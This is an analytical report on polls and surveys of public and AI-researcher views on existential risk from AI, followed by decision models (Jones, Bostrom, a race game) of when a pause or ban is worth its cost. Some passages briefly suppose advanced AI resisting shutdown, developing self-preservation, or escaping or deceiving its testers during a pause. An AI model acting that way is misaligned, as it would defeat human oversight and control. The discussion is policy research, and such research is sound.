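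The data are from 2023, and nobody appears to have repeated the analysis on a newer sample. Since then, AI has become far more capable and its dangers have become a regular topic in the news. The correlation could have risen if people's views have become firmer and more consistent, or fallen if worry has spread to people who dislike regulation. The correlation of 0.6 is still the best available figure for the public, but it is for fear of AI in general.

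### Supporters of restraint who do not expect extinction

An April 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, does separate extinction from other harms. It surveyed 2,444 American adults, and the results were adjusted to match the population. Respondents heard both sides of the debate over the pause proposed in the open letter of March 2023, and 51 percent supported the pause while 25 percent opposed it. Only 22 percent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years.

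Even if all of that 22 percent supported the pause, the other 29 percentage points of support would have come from people who did not consider extinction even moderately likely within that time. Most of the public's support for the pause therefore did not depend on expecting a catastrophe.

These supporters may still have seen some existential risk. "Slightly likely" was one of the answers below "moderately likely", and people may use it for quite large probabilities. In a later survey by the same organisation, half of the respondents put the probability of extinction from AI at 15 percent or more, and about 13 percent of them put it at exactly zero. Someone who thinks there is a 15 percent chance that AI will kill everyone could easily call this slightly likely and still have a strong reason to want a pause.

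The number of people who support restraint without believing in the risk depends heavily on what a pollster counts as believing, including whether the question sets a time limit. A YouGov poll that Rethink Priorities partly repeated set no limit, and 44 percent called extinction from AI somewhat or very likely, twice the share in the Rethink Priorities poll. Between 58 and 61 percent supported a pause, depending on how YouGov described it. On those figures, people who did not think extinction likely could account for as little as 14 percentage points of the support. Newer polls without a time limit show even wider belief in the risk. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, reports that 53 percent of 1,770 adults told YouGov in October 2025 that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity.

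A regression by Rethink Priorities gives better evidence about extinction than the AIMS score does. Among people with the same everyday worry about AI and the same expectation of overall harm, those who thought extinction within 50 years more likely were more supportive of a pause. Fear of extinction therefore seems to be linked to support for a pause separately from a general dislike of AI. Worry and expected harm were also each separately linked to support, and people who clearly expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose the pause.

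Seventy percent of respondents supported a different form of restraint, in which a federal agency would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. People who expected more good than harm from AI were again less likely to agree, but this time the links with worry and with belief in extinction were too uncertain to rely on. This may be because product regulation is a familiar idea that people support for many everyday reasons, while a pause makes more sense to someone who fears where the research is heading.

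Older people were the age group most supportive of a pause, but they were less inclined than young people to think AI at all likely to cause extinction, and much more doubtful that it would ever become more intelligent than people. Women were also more supportive of a pause than men but more doubtful that AI would overtake human intelligence. They expected fewer benefits from AI, which may explain their answers. Within any one group, people who think extinction is likely can still be more supportive of a pause, but a campaigner who looked for supporters only among people who expect superintelligence would miss many of them.

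Most supporters of restraint can't have been thinking about AI very often, since 72 percent of adults said they worried about its negative effects only a little or not at all in their daily lives. When Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42 percent chose nuclear war and 4 percent chose AI, the lowest share for any of the five specific threats listed.

Conversely, some people see a danger from AI but do not support a ban. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 59 percent of the public agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, but only 31 percent supported banning AI that has it. At least 28 percent therefore saw an added danger and did not support the ban. Some of them probably preferred a milder measure, because 66 percent wanted immediate regulation.

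### Why people reject the statement on extinction risk

People can disagree with a statement about existential risk from AI and still believe in the risk. A Rethink Priorities survey found that 59 percent of Americans agreed, and 26 percent disagreed, with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) one-sentence statement, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. For a later study, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 new participants and sorted the written explanations of the 342 who disagreed by theme. An explanation could count under several themes.

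The most common explanation, in 36 percent of the answers, was that other problems matter more. One participant wrote that AI is "not nuclear war bad", and many mentioned climate change. About 23 percent said AI would not cause extinction, and 22 percent said it was not a threat yet. Nearly 9 percent said people would stay in control of AI, and the same share mentioned the benefits of AI. Fewer than 3 percent dismissed the danger as science fiction.

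Many of these people objected to the ranking. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous but less urgent than climate change should disagree with the statement, and might still vote for a pause. Some who did reject the idea of extinction from AI wanted companies to use it carefully and under supervision. The figures don't show that three quarters of those who disagreed believed in the risk. David Moss, who wrote the study, points out that people who gave another reason may also disbelieve in extinction, and that people do not always know the true reasons for their opinions.

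Agreement with this sentence varies a good deal between groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares a July 2023 poll of 1,001 US voters, of whom 70 percent agreed, with a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, of whom about 40 percent did. The students may have agreed less often because they put other problems first, rather than because they were more sceptical of the risk. In the Rethink Priorities study, 43 percent of the younger participants who disagreed named other priorities, compared with 28 percent of the older ones.

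### Many reasons for the same answer

In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, listed six risks of superhuman AI and asked whether each was a good or a bad reason not to develop it. Sixty-six percent of respondents called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason. About as many said the same about AI becoming impossible to control (66 percent) and power becoming concentrated in whoever creates it (65 percent). At least 61 percent called each of the six risks a good reason.

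Fear of extinction did not stand out from the other five reasons, as it should have if it were the main source of support for restraint. Either people have several reasons at once, or those who dislike superhuman AI approve of nearly any argument against it. The answers don't show which, but they are strong evidence that people can oppose superintelligence without thinking about extinction.

Another 23 percent called potential extinction a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. Most of them probably thought extinction too unlikely to count, rather than acceptable, since nobody had asked them to assume that it was a real possibility. The question therefore does not measure what they would think about restraint if they believed the risk was real.

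Nearly three quarters of the same respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. The institute's wording probably increased support. Before the questions, respondents read that several large companies intended to build superhuman AI, that many researchers thought it could arrive within months of expert-level AI, and that critics warned of "extreme risks". The text also mentioned enormous benefits, but it gave respondents who had never thought about the subject the impression that it was urgent.

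The institute also tested what respondents knew about AI's present abilities. Among those with high scores, 79 percent called potential extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of those with low scores. The institute concludes that people who know more about AI recognise its risks more readily and want stronger regulation. However, some questions were about whether AI can already deceive people and act against being shut down, and the correct answer was yes. People who were already alarmed about AI would have been more likely to answer yes, so part of the link between knowledge and concern comes from the test's design.

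Measuring knowledge in another way gives the opposite result. Among people who described their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert, 46 percent supported unrestricted development, as did 52 percent of those who worked in AI. Yet heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among the AI workers, so more than half supported each approach and some must have supported both. Survey answers like these may not all reflect settled attitudes.

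### What AI researchers estimate and what they want

The research group AI Impacts has the longest record of AI researchers' risk estimates. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, says in the group's *FAQ* that she led its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Their median estimate was a 5 percent chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species, which is close to this report's definition of existential risk.

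The latest survey's results came out in September 2026, almost two years after the researchers answered. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses in December 2024, received replies from about 10 percent and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median risk estimate had doubled to 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave at least 10 percent and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

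The doubling is less dramatic than it sounds, because people favor round numbers such as 5 and 10 and few answer 7. Only 51 percent answered 10 or above, so the median would have dropped if two in every hundred researchers had answered 5 instead. Wording also greatly affects such forecasts. The same researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098.

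High risk estimates do not seem to produce agreement about how fast AI should progress. The 2023 respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity's future, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). About two thirds thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of them gave at least a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. A researcher with these views could reasonably want faster progress to reach the good outcomes sooner, or slower progress to avoid the bad ones.

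The headline results of these surveys report risk estimates and preferred pace of AI progress separately, so they do not show whether the researchers who put the risk at 25 percent are the ones who want slower progress. AI Impacts could find out by comparing the answers of people who received both questions. This would be especially useful because its samples are large and it asks for a numerical estimate of the risk.

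Some researchers object to surveys asking for the probability of extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the question itself promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. He was invited to take the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. If many sceptics did the same, the survey overstates the profession's concern. Grace and colleagues say they took significant steps to minimise bias and checked whether some groups were more likely to take part than others. The latest sample may also be missing researchers who are more worried about AI, since its organisers think it has too few people from the leading AI companies, who now publish less.

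Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them, and reports that existential risk was not a prominent concern. This is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, because a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent when asked for a number and still spend far more time worrying about misinformation. Similarly, in 2023 many members of the public thought extinction possible, but few named AI as its most likely cause. The worries people raise unprompted may matter as much for predicting support for restraint as the probabilities they give.

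The most recent figures on support for slowing AI development come from a small survey of 103 AI researchers, which the online publication Cybernews conducted in the first days of October 2026. Nearly 40 percent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. About 64 percent thought it somewhat or very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

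However, only 29 percent expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be negative, and almost half expected it to be good. If both articles describe the same survey, at least a fifth of these researchers wanted to slow or stop advanced AI without expecting it to turn out badly. They may think a good outcome depends on taking more time. A sample of 103 is too small to give precise figures, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due only to who happened to reply.

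### Beliefs about control and when to build AGI

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compares experts' beliefs about risk with their preferred pace of AI development, although it does not use numerical estimates of risk. The 111 respondents, who all had experience in machine learning, rated nine statements on a five-point scale. They also chose when humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defines as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The choices were never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible.

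The correlation between when respondents wanted AGI and how serious they thought the risk was ranked among the strongest in the data. Those who wanted AGI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, while those who never wanted it gave 1.8. Since 3.4 is only slightly above the neutral rating of 3, wanting AGI soon did not require much confidence that people could always turn it off.

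Field finds that the beliefs form two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can switch it off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks, and they would rather have AGI sooner. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent, expect advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, and are more cautious about building it.

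Anyone who believes that AI will have no goals of its own rejects the second premise of the argument for existential risk, and anyone who believes that people can switch it off rejects the fourth. The experts who rejected one of these premises tended to reject the other. They may have drawn both conclusions from the same idea of what AI is, or they may have formed an overall view first and then agreed with the statements that fit it.

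Experts can also take catastrophic risks from AI seriously and still think people exaggerate them. Seventy-seven percent of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both. An expert who puts the risk at 2 percent and hears colleagues talk about 50 percent could consistently hold both views, but a pollster who asked only one of the questions would misjudge that expert.

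Field's other main finding was that many machine learning experts did not know the basic ideas of AI safety. For instance, 63 percent had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different final goals share the same intermediate goals. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI more capable than themselves, 15 percent agreed that people could always switch an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

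Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so knowledge of that idea accounted for about 5 percent of the variance in the belief. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety. Around ten participants were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship that funded the study. They knew the terms and were by far the most concerned group, so they alone may have produced much of the correlation.

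Field also tested whether a short text would change the experts' minds. Each participant read one of four, chosen at random: an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, a warning about several technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic forecast of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. They then rated the nine statements again. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing, but the shift towards concern was small for every text and could have been due to chance. Some participants objected that an author had simply extended a trend line into the future.

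Field takes this resistance as a sign that the two worldviews are robust, but it may also reflect the small sample. Only 87 people reached the final part, or about 22 readers for each text, which is too few to detect anything but a large change. The result makes it unlikely that five minutes of reading turns many sceptical experts into concerned ones, but a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

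## How large a risk would make restraint worth its cost

Raising a sceptic's risk estimate changes their attitude to restraint only if the new estimate is high enough. How high it has to be depends on what they think restraint would achieve and what people would have to give up for it.

### A formula for the threshold

Let p be the risk estimate without restraint, r the efficacy of the restraint, L the loss in a catastrophe and C the cost of the restraint, in the same unit as L (years of life, for instance). Restraint removes a share r of the risk, so on average it prevents a loss of p × r × L. It is worth its cost when

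p × r × L > C.

If r is positive, dividing both sides by r × L gives the threshold that the risk estimate has to exceed:

p* = C / (r × L).

Suppose someone thinks a pause would cost a hundredth as much as a catastrophe, so C/L is 0.01. Their threshold is 0.01/0.5, or 2 percent, if they expect the pause to halve the risk, and 0.01/0.05, or 20 percent, if they expect it to remove only a twentieth. If they expect it to remove less than a hundredth of the risk, the threshold is above 100 percent, so no risk estimate would be high enough to justify the pause. The same is true if they expect the pause to have no effect on the risk or to increase it.

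Now suppose that he starts out as a sceptic with a risk estimate of 0.1 percent, and something persuades him to raise it to 10 percent:

| Efficacy he expects (r) | Threshold (p*) | Attitude at 0.1 percent | Attitude at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 percent | opposes the pause | supports it |
| 0.05 | 20 percent | opposes the pause | still opposes it |
| 0 or less | none | opposes the pause | still opposes it |

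If he puts the pause's efficacy at 0.5, a hundredfold rise in his risk estimate raises the benefit he expects from a twentieth of the cost to five times the cost. If he puts it at 0.05, the same rise brings the benefit to only half the cost. In the second case, a researcher who saw only that his attitude had not changed might call him stubborn, when in fact he doubts that the pause would reduce the risk by much.

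All five reasons for opposing restraint fit into the formula. Disbelief in the danger makes p small, and doubts about rivals or enforcement make r small. Hopes for AI's benefits and objections to the means of restraint both raise C. Someone who would welcome a successor to humanity would set L low.

The ratio of 0.01 is only an illustration. A six-month pause delays the benefits of AI, whereas a permanent ban gives up many of them for good, so the ban has a much higher C. To estimate it, let U₁ be the value of a future in which superintelligence goes well, and U₀ the value of a future without it. A ban that works perfectly has an efficacy of 1 and costs the difference, U₁ − U₀. A catastrophe costs all of U₁. The threshold is therefore

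p* = (U₁ − U₀) / U₁ = 1 − U₀/U₁.

If superintelligence would make the future twice as good, the ban is worthwhile only if the existential risk is above 50 percent. The economist Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have both made calculations of this form. The thresholds they find range from about 1 percent to more than 99 percent, mostly because they make different assumptions about how much better the future would be.

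### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asks how much existential risk a society should accept for faster economic growth. *American Economic Review: Insights* published a later version, *The AI Dilemma*, in 2024. The numbers here are from the 2023 working paper.

In Jones's simpler model, a society chooses how many years, T, to use an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate g, so consumption grows from c₀ to c₀ × e^(gT). Each year also carries a risk δ of ending humanity, so the chance of survival is e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once.

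Using the AI for one more year is worthwhile as long as the extra growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. This is true when v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, is below g/δ. Jones estimates v for the United States from the sums Americans implicitly accept for taking risks with their lives. Based on these sums, a year of life is worth about $250,000. Annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is about 6.

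Jones sets the growth rate with AI (g) at 10 percent, five times the rate of the past 150 years, and tries annual existential risks (δ) of 1 and 2 percent, which he says are "completely made up". If the risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5. Americans already value a year of life at 6 times their annual consumption, so in his model they should not use the AI at all. If the risk is 1 percent, g/δ is 10, and they should use it until they are rich enough to value a year of life at 10 times their annual consumption.

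How long that takes depends on how quickly people tire of getting richer. Jones uses a standard utility function, a formula for how much well-being a person gets from consumption c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1.

Being dead counts as zero well-being, and the constant ū makes being alive better than that. The higher the curvature γ, the faster extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can grow without limit, but with γ above 1 it can never exceed ū, however rich people become.

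Let c be consumption relative to today's. With γ = 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + log c, which reaches 10 when log c is 4 and consumption is 55 times today's. Reaching that level takes 40 years and carries a 33 percent risk of extinction. With γ = 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57 percent. That takes four and a half years and carries a risk of about 4 percent. With γ = 3, the risk worth taking is about 2 percent.

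Rich and poor people should therefore disagree about AI even if they share the same risk estimate. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 and should want to use the AI even at a 2 percent annual risk. Someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 and should refuse even at a 1 percent annual risk.

### Longer lives change Jones's answer

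Jones's other model is closer to the choice between a permanent ban and going ahead. Society takes the existential risk once, when it adopts the AI, and if it survives it enjoys the benefits from then on. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. Jones compares growth of 10 percent with a "singularity" in which consumption becomes infinite immediately, and he also considers what happens if AI halves the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. These are the highest risks worth taking:

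| Curvature (γ) | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7 percent. Well-being today is already 6 on a scale with a ceiling of 7, so getting richer cannot raise it by more than a sixth. If consumption would otherwise stay where it is, the threshold is 1 − 6/7, or 14 percent. But ordinary growth would in time bring people closer to the ceiling anyway, which halves the advantage of getting there now and lowers the threshold to 7 percent.

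The value of a longer life has no such ceiling in the model. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year, plus the annual chance of dying. With a death rate of 1 percent, the total discount is 2 percent a year, and an endless stream of life-years is worth 50 years today. With a death rate of 0.5 percent, it is worth about 67. A gamble on AI that would halve the death rate in this way breaks even at an existential risk of 25 percent, before counting any extra wealth.

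Jones finds the results for γ of 1 or less unappealing because they would justify nearly any risk of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Much of economics also assumes a higher γ. In the other two rows, the threshold depends mainly on whether AI will make people live longer. A sceptic whose estimate of the risk rises from 0.1 to 10 percent should want a ban if they expect AI to bring only wealth, but not if they expect it to double the human lifespan.

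*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which also asks what risk a benevolent planner would accept for faster growth, notes that Altman, Amodei and Musk have estimated the existential risk from AI at about 10 to 25 percent while their companies continue to develop it. With γ at 2 or 3, the planner would reject a risk that high if AI brought only growth, but accept it if AI also halved the death rate. These company leaders may therefore be acting consistently with their stated beliefs, although the model doesn't show that they reason this way.

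Jones leaves out two considerations that would favour restraint. Waiting might allow researchers to make AI safer, but in his model delay does not improve safety. He also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of people. He acknowledges that many people feel these are different, and that this could lower the risk they should accept. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to include possible safety gains during a pause. A correction to the computer code in August 2025 showed that pausing for some time was the best choice in some cases.

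### Bostrom's argument from people now alive

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about existential risk from AI, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he argues that people now alive may have good reason to accept a high risk. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation and will die fairly soon without it. Likewise, about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die of something if nobody develops superintelligence.

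Bostrom's simplest calculation compares developing superintelligence immediately with never developing it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If it goes well, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's chance of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old today, which would give people another 1,400 years on average. Going ahead therefore raises life expectancy if the risk that superintelligence kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

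The 97 percent threshold depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would extend the average remaining life from 40 to 1,400 years. If it extended it to only 60 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. The threshold also depends on whether people value a year in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom's later models include a discount rate of 3 percent, and applying that rate to the simple choice lowers the threshold from 97 to 44 percent. With both the 60-year figure and the discount rate, the threshold is 15 percent.

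A similar calculation covers quality of life. If life with superintelligence were twice as good as life today, the 33 percent would rise to 67 percent, but the 97 percent could barely rise. Bostrom also considers that people may value their first decades more than their thousandth year. He notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. His calculations allow for this by giving additional years fairly mildly diminishing value, which makes somewhat longer delays worthwhile but doesn't change the overall results.

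Someone who thinks that 70 or 80 years is a full life, and that more would add little, should accept much less risk. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and agrees that it would favour a significantly later launch. He rejects it because people's doubts about living longer may come from the illness and loneliness of old age, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life to spend the rest in excellent health.

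### How long to wait

A permanent ban and an immediate launch are not the only options. In Bostrom's timing model, the initial risk p₀ falls by a fixed share every year as safety research advances. Meanwhile people go on dying at a rate m₀ of 2.5 percent a year, compared with a rate m₁ of 0.07 percent after a successful launch. If s is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, the best time to wait is

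t* = (1/s) × ln[ p₀ × (m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁) ].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best not to wait at all. The formula gives these waiting times:

| Initial risk | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
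| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits make sense when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If research achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls, so a long wait makes sense only if the initial risk is very high. If research is very fast, it is soon finished and a long wait is unnecessary.

A pause's efficacy is the share of the risk that it removes. With these death rates, a one-year pause that removes half of the risk is justified if the risk is above about 5 percent, while one that removes a tenth is justified only above about 20 percent. A sceptic whose estimate of the risk rises from 0.1 to 10 percent should therefore support the first pause and oppose the second, even if they care only about people now alive and expect superintelligence to let them live for 1,400 years. Bostrom's 97 percent figure is an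 argument against giving up superintelligence forever, but a much weaker one against a pause that reduces the risk.

Bostrom thinks a pause could be worthwhile if it comes late. Until someone has built a system capable of becoming superintelligent, safety researchers have to work on weaker substitutes. Once such a system exists, they can test it and use its abilities in their research, so he expects a burst of safety progress that fades after a year or so. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and then wait for months or a few years before deploying the system, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests reveal how dangerous the system is, the length of the wait should depend on their results.

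Waiting until later to pause is a form of restraint, but it conflicts with most of the pauses campaigners have proposed, which would stop development before the dangerous system exists. The case for waiting also assumes that people can recognise the right moment to pause, and that the system can't escape or deceive its testers while they study it. If they can't contain it, some of the risk comes before the pause.

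Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. Some would make it less effective or even counterproductive. For example, computer hardware could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances in a dangerous leap afterwards. Others would do different harm, such as causing an economic recession. A pause could also become a permanent ban, and a person who fears this should weigh the pause's benefits against the losses from a ban. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

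### Counting future generations

All of Bostrom's calculations leave out people who do not exist yet. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he had planned to analyse their interests too but left this for future work, which "might never get done".

Including future generations can greatly change the best waiting time. In a year of waiting, about one in 40 people now alive will die, but humanity will almost certainly survive. If humanity's survival is what matters, the main danger of waiting is that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys it first. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined, and to increase it if the risk from AI is comparatively low.

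In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord put the total existential risk over about a century at one in six, with roughly 10 percentage points coming from AI. That leaves a little under 0.1 percent a year for everything else. Suppose this background risk is 0.1 percent a year, a successful superintelligence would remove it, and the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth every year. Humanity would then have the best chance of surviving if developers waited 29 years, until the risk from AI was just below 1 percent. For people now alive, the best wait is eight months on Bostrom's assumptions.

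Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs these same two kinds of risk and finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk. Binder therefore warns that spreading safety techniques won't always reduce existential risk. A selfish developer waiting for the risk to fall to 20 percent might use better techniques to launch AGI sooner, at a level of risk where a developer concerned for humanity would still wait.

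Jones's results are less clear-cut. When he gives the future more weight, the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if γ is 2, because extinction would destroy more of what people value. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the highest acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. This is partly because he holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In another example, with a fixed number of births each year, doubling the lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

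These high thresholds come from comparing building AI now with never building it. A permanent ban would deny future generations the longer lives that AI would bring, but after a 30-year pause almost all of them would still get those lives, with less risk of never being born. Concern for future people can therefore be a reason both to oppose a permanent ban and to support a long pause.

### Replies to Bostrom

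The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who has long warned about AI, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls that position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom's assumptions imply that older people should be keener than younger ones to go ahead, since they have fewer years to lose and less time to wait. But someone who thinks a catastrophe likely, and who cares more about the next seven years than about the next thousand, can reasonably share Häggström's view.

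A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicts that people will quote the result without its assumptions, and that a correct calculation of life-years that leaves out nearly all the moral and practical problems will lend support to a vague sense that faster is better. The commenter also objects that the calculation omits things ordinary people want, such as happy lives for their children, a world that does not end, and a world they can understand.

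In an answer he apparently wrote himself, Bostrom agrees that people have such preferences. He says he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people, but that this view could be one part of a better one and is therefore worth studying separately. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it also means that nobody should take 97 percent as Bostrom's own threshold for a ban.

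Another critic pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the simple model would justify killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. The reply was that the model shows only when average life expectancy rises, not what is acceptable, and that it ignores how the gains are distributed. The average can be the same whether everyone shares a risk of death or most people are certain to be sacrificed, but many people who would accept some shared risk would refuse any such sacrifice.

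### Whether the public would accept the gamble

These models describe what people should want if they hold certain values. To find out what people actually want, a pollster could describe a good outcome and a waiting period, then ask respondents for the highest risk of extinction they would accept. Such questions are hard to find in published polls.

The website *Should we build ASI* comes closest to posing this question. It asks visitors to imagine that experts can build superintelligence and will do so only if a majority of the world votes yes. In this scenario, there is a 90 percent chance of utopia, in which AI cures all diseases, people live as long as they want and everyone is richer than the richest person alive today, and a 10 percent chance that every human being is killed. The tally wouldn't measure public opinion, because anyone who finds the page can vote. The page also quotes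 AI researchers and executives who put the risk at 10 to 20 percent. It doesn't offer the choice of waiting until the risk is lower.

The wording would still be useful in a proper survey. A person who followed Bostrom's simplest model would vote yes, and so would one who followed Jones's model with longer lives. If most people voted no, that would mean they either value something these models leave out or don't believe in the promised utopia. A pollster could distinguish between the two explanations by asking different groups about risks of 0.1, 1, 10 and 50 percent, with and without the chance of living longer.

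The evidence so far is only indirect. If people followed Bostrom's reasoning, older people would be the most eager for superintelligence. But in Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, older Americans were the age group most supportive of a pause. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, they were somewhat less likely than younger Americans to say that AI was developing too fast, but a majority still said so. Neither poll mentioned that AI might let them live for centuries, and probably few of them assumed it.

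People may also struggle with the multiplication in the threshold formula. When psychologists asked 2,072 people to divide resources between existential risks, participants responded sensibly to how much spending would reduce each risk, which corresponds to r. But they gave too little to the risks humanity was less likely to survive. Describing the risks as chances of survival did not correct this mistake.

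## Whether people think restraint would work: rival countries, enforcement and trust

Someone who comes to believe that superintelligence could kill everyone may still see no point in a pause if they expect other countries to carry on. President Trump resists a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times. People who become convinced of the risk may keep this objection or drop it, depending partly on whether they picture one country stopping alone or several stopping together under rules they can check.

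### The race argument

In its usual form, the argument has four steps:

1. If one country stops developing advanced AI, its rivals will continue.
2. One of them will build superintelligence anyway, so the existential risk remains.
3. The country that stopped will lose its economic and military advantage.
4. It will have paid a high price for no extra safety, so it should not stop.

The first step is a prediction about the rivals, and it is weaker if they are racing mainly because they fear falling behind. If America stopped, China might speed up to take the lead, or it might feel free to slow down too. The second step assumes that the rivals can develop the technology by themselves. If they depend on copying the leader's methods or buying its chips, they will slow down when it does. A rival with nobody close behind it might also take more time over safety, which would reduce the risk.

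The third step conflicts with the fear of losing control. Superintelligence gives a country a military advantage only if the country can control it. Someone certain that no country could control it would see no value in winning the race, because the winner would die along with everyone else. But most people who accept the risk are not certain, so they still see some value in winning.

A made-up example shows how the risk estimate affects the argument. Countries A and B each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, A values the result at 100. If both race and humanity survives, A values it at 110, because AI has made everyone richer. Racing alone and surviving is worth 130 to A, while holding back as B races is worth 60. A catastrophe is worth 0, and it is equally likely whether one country races or both do. Multiplying each value by the chance of survival gives what A can expect:

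| Risk if anyone races | A's choice | If B holds back | If B races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | hold back | 100 | 48 |
| 20 percent | race | 104 | 88 |
| 30 percent | hold back | 100 | 42 |
| 30 percent | race | 91 | 77 |

At a risk of 20 percent, A does better by racing whatever B does. If B reasons the same way, both race and get 88, although each would have got 100 if both had held back, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. At 30 percent, A races only if it expects B to race. The change comes at about 23 percent, where racing alone is worth no more than holding back together.

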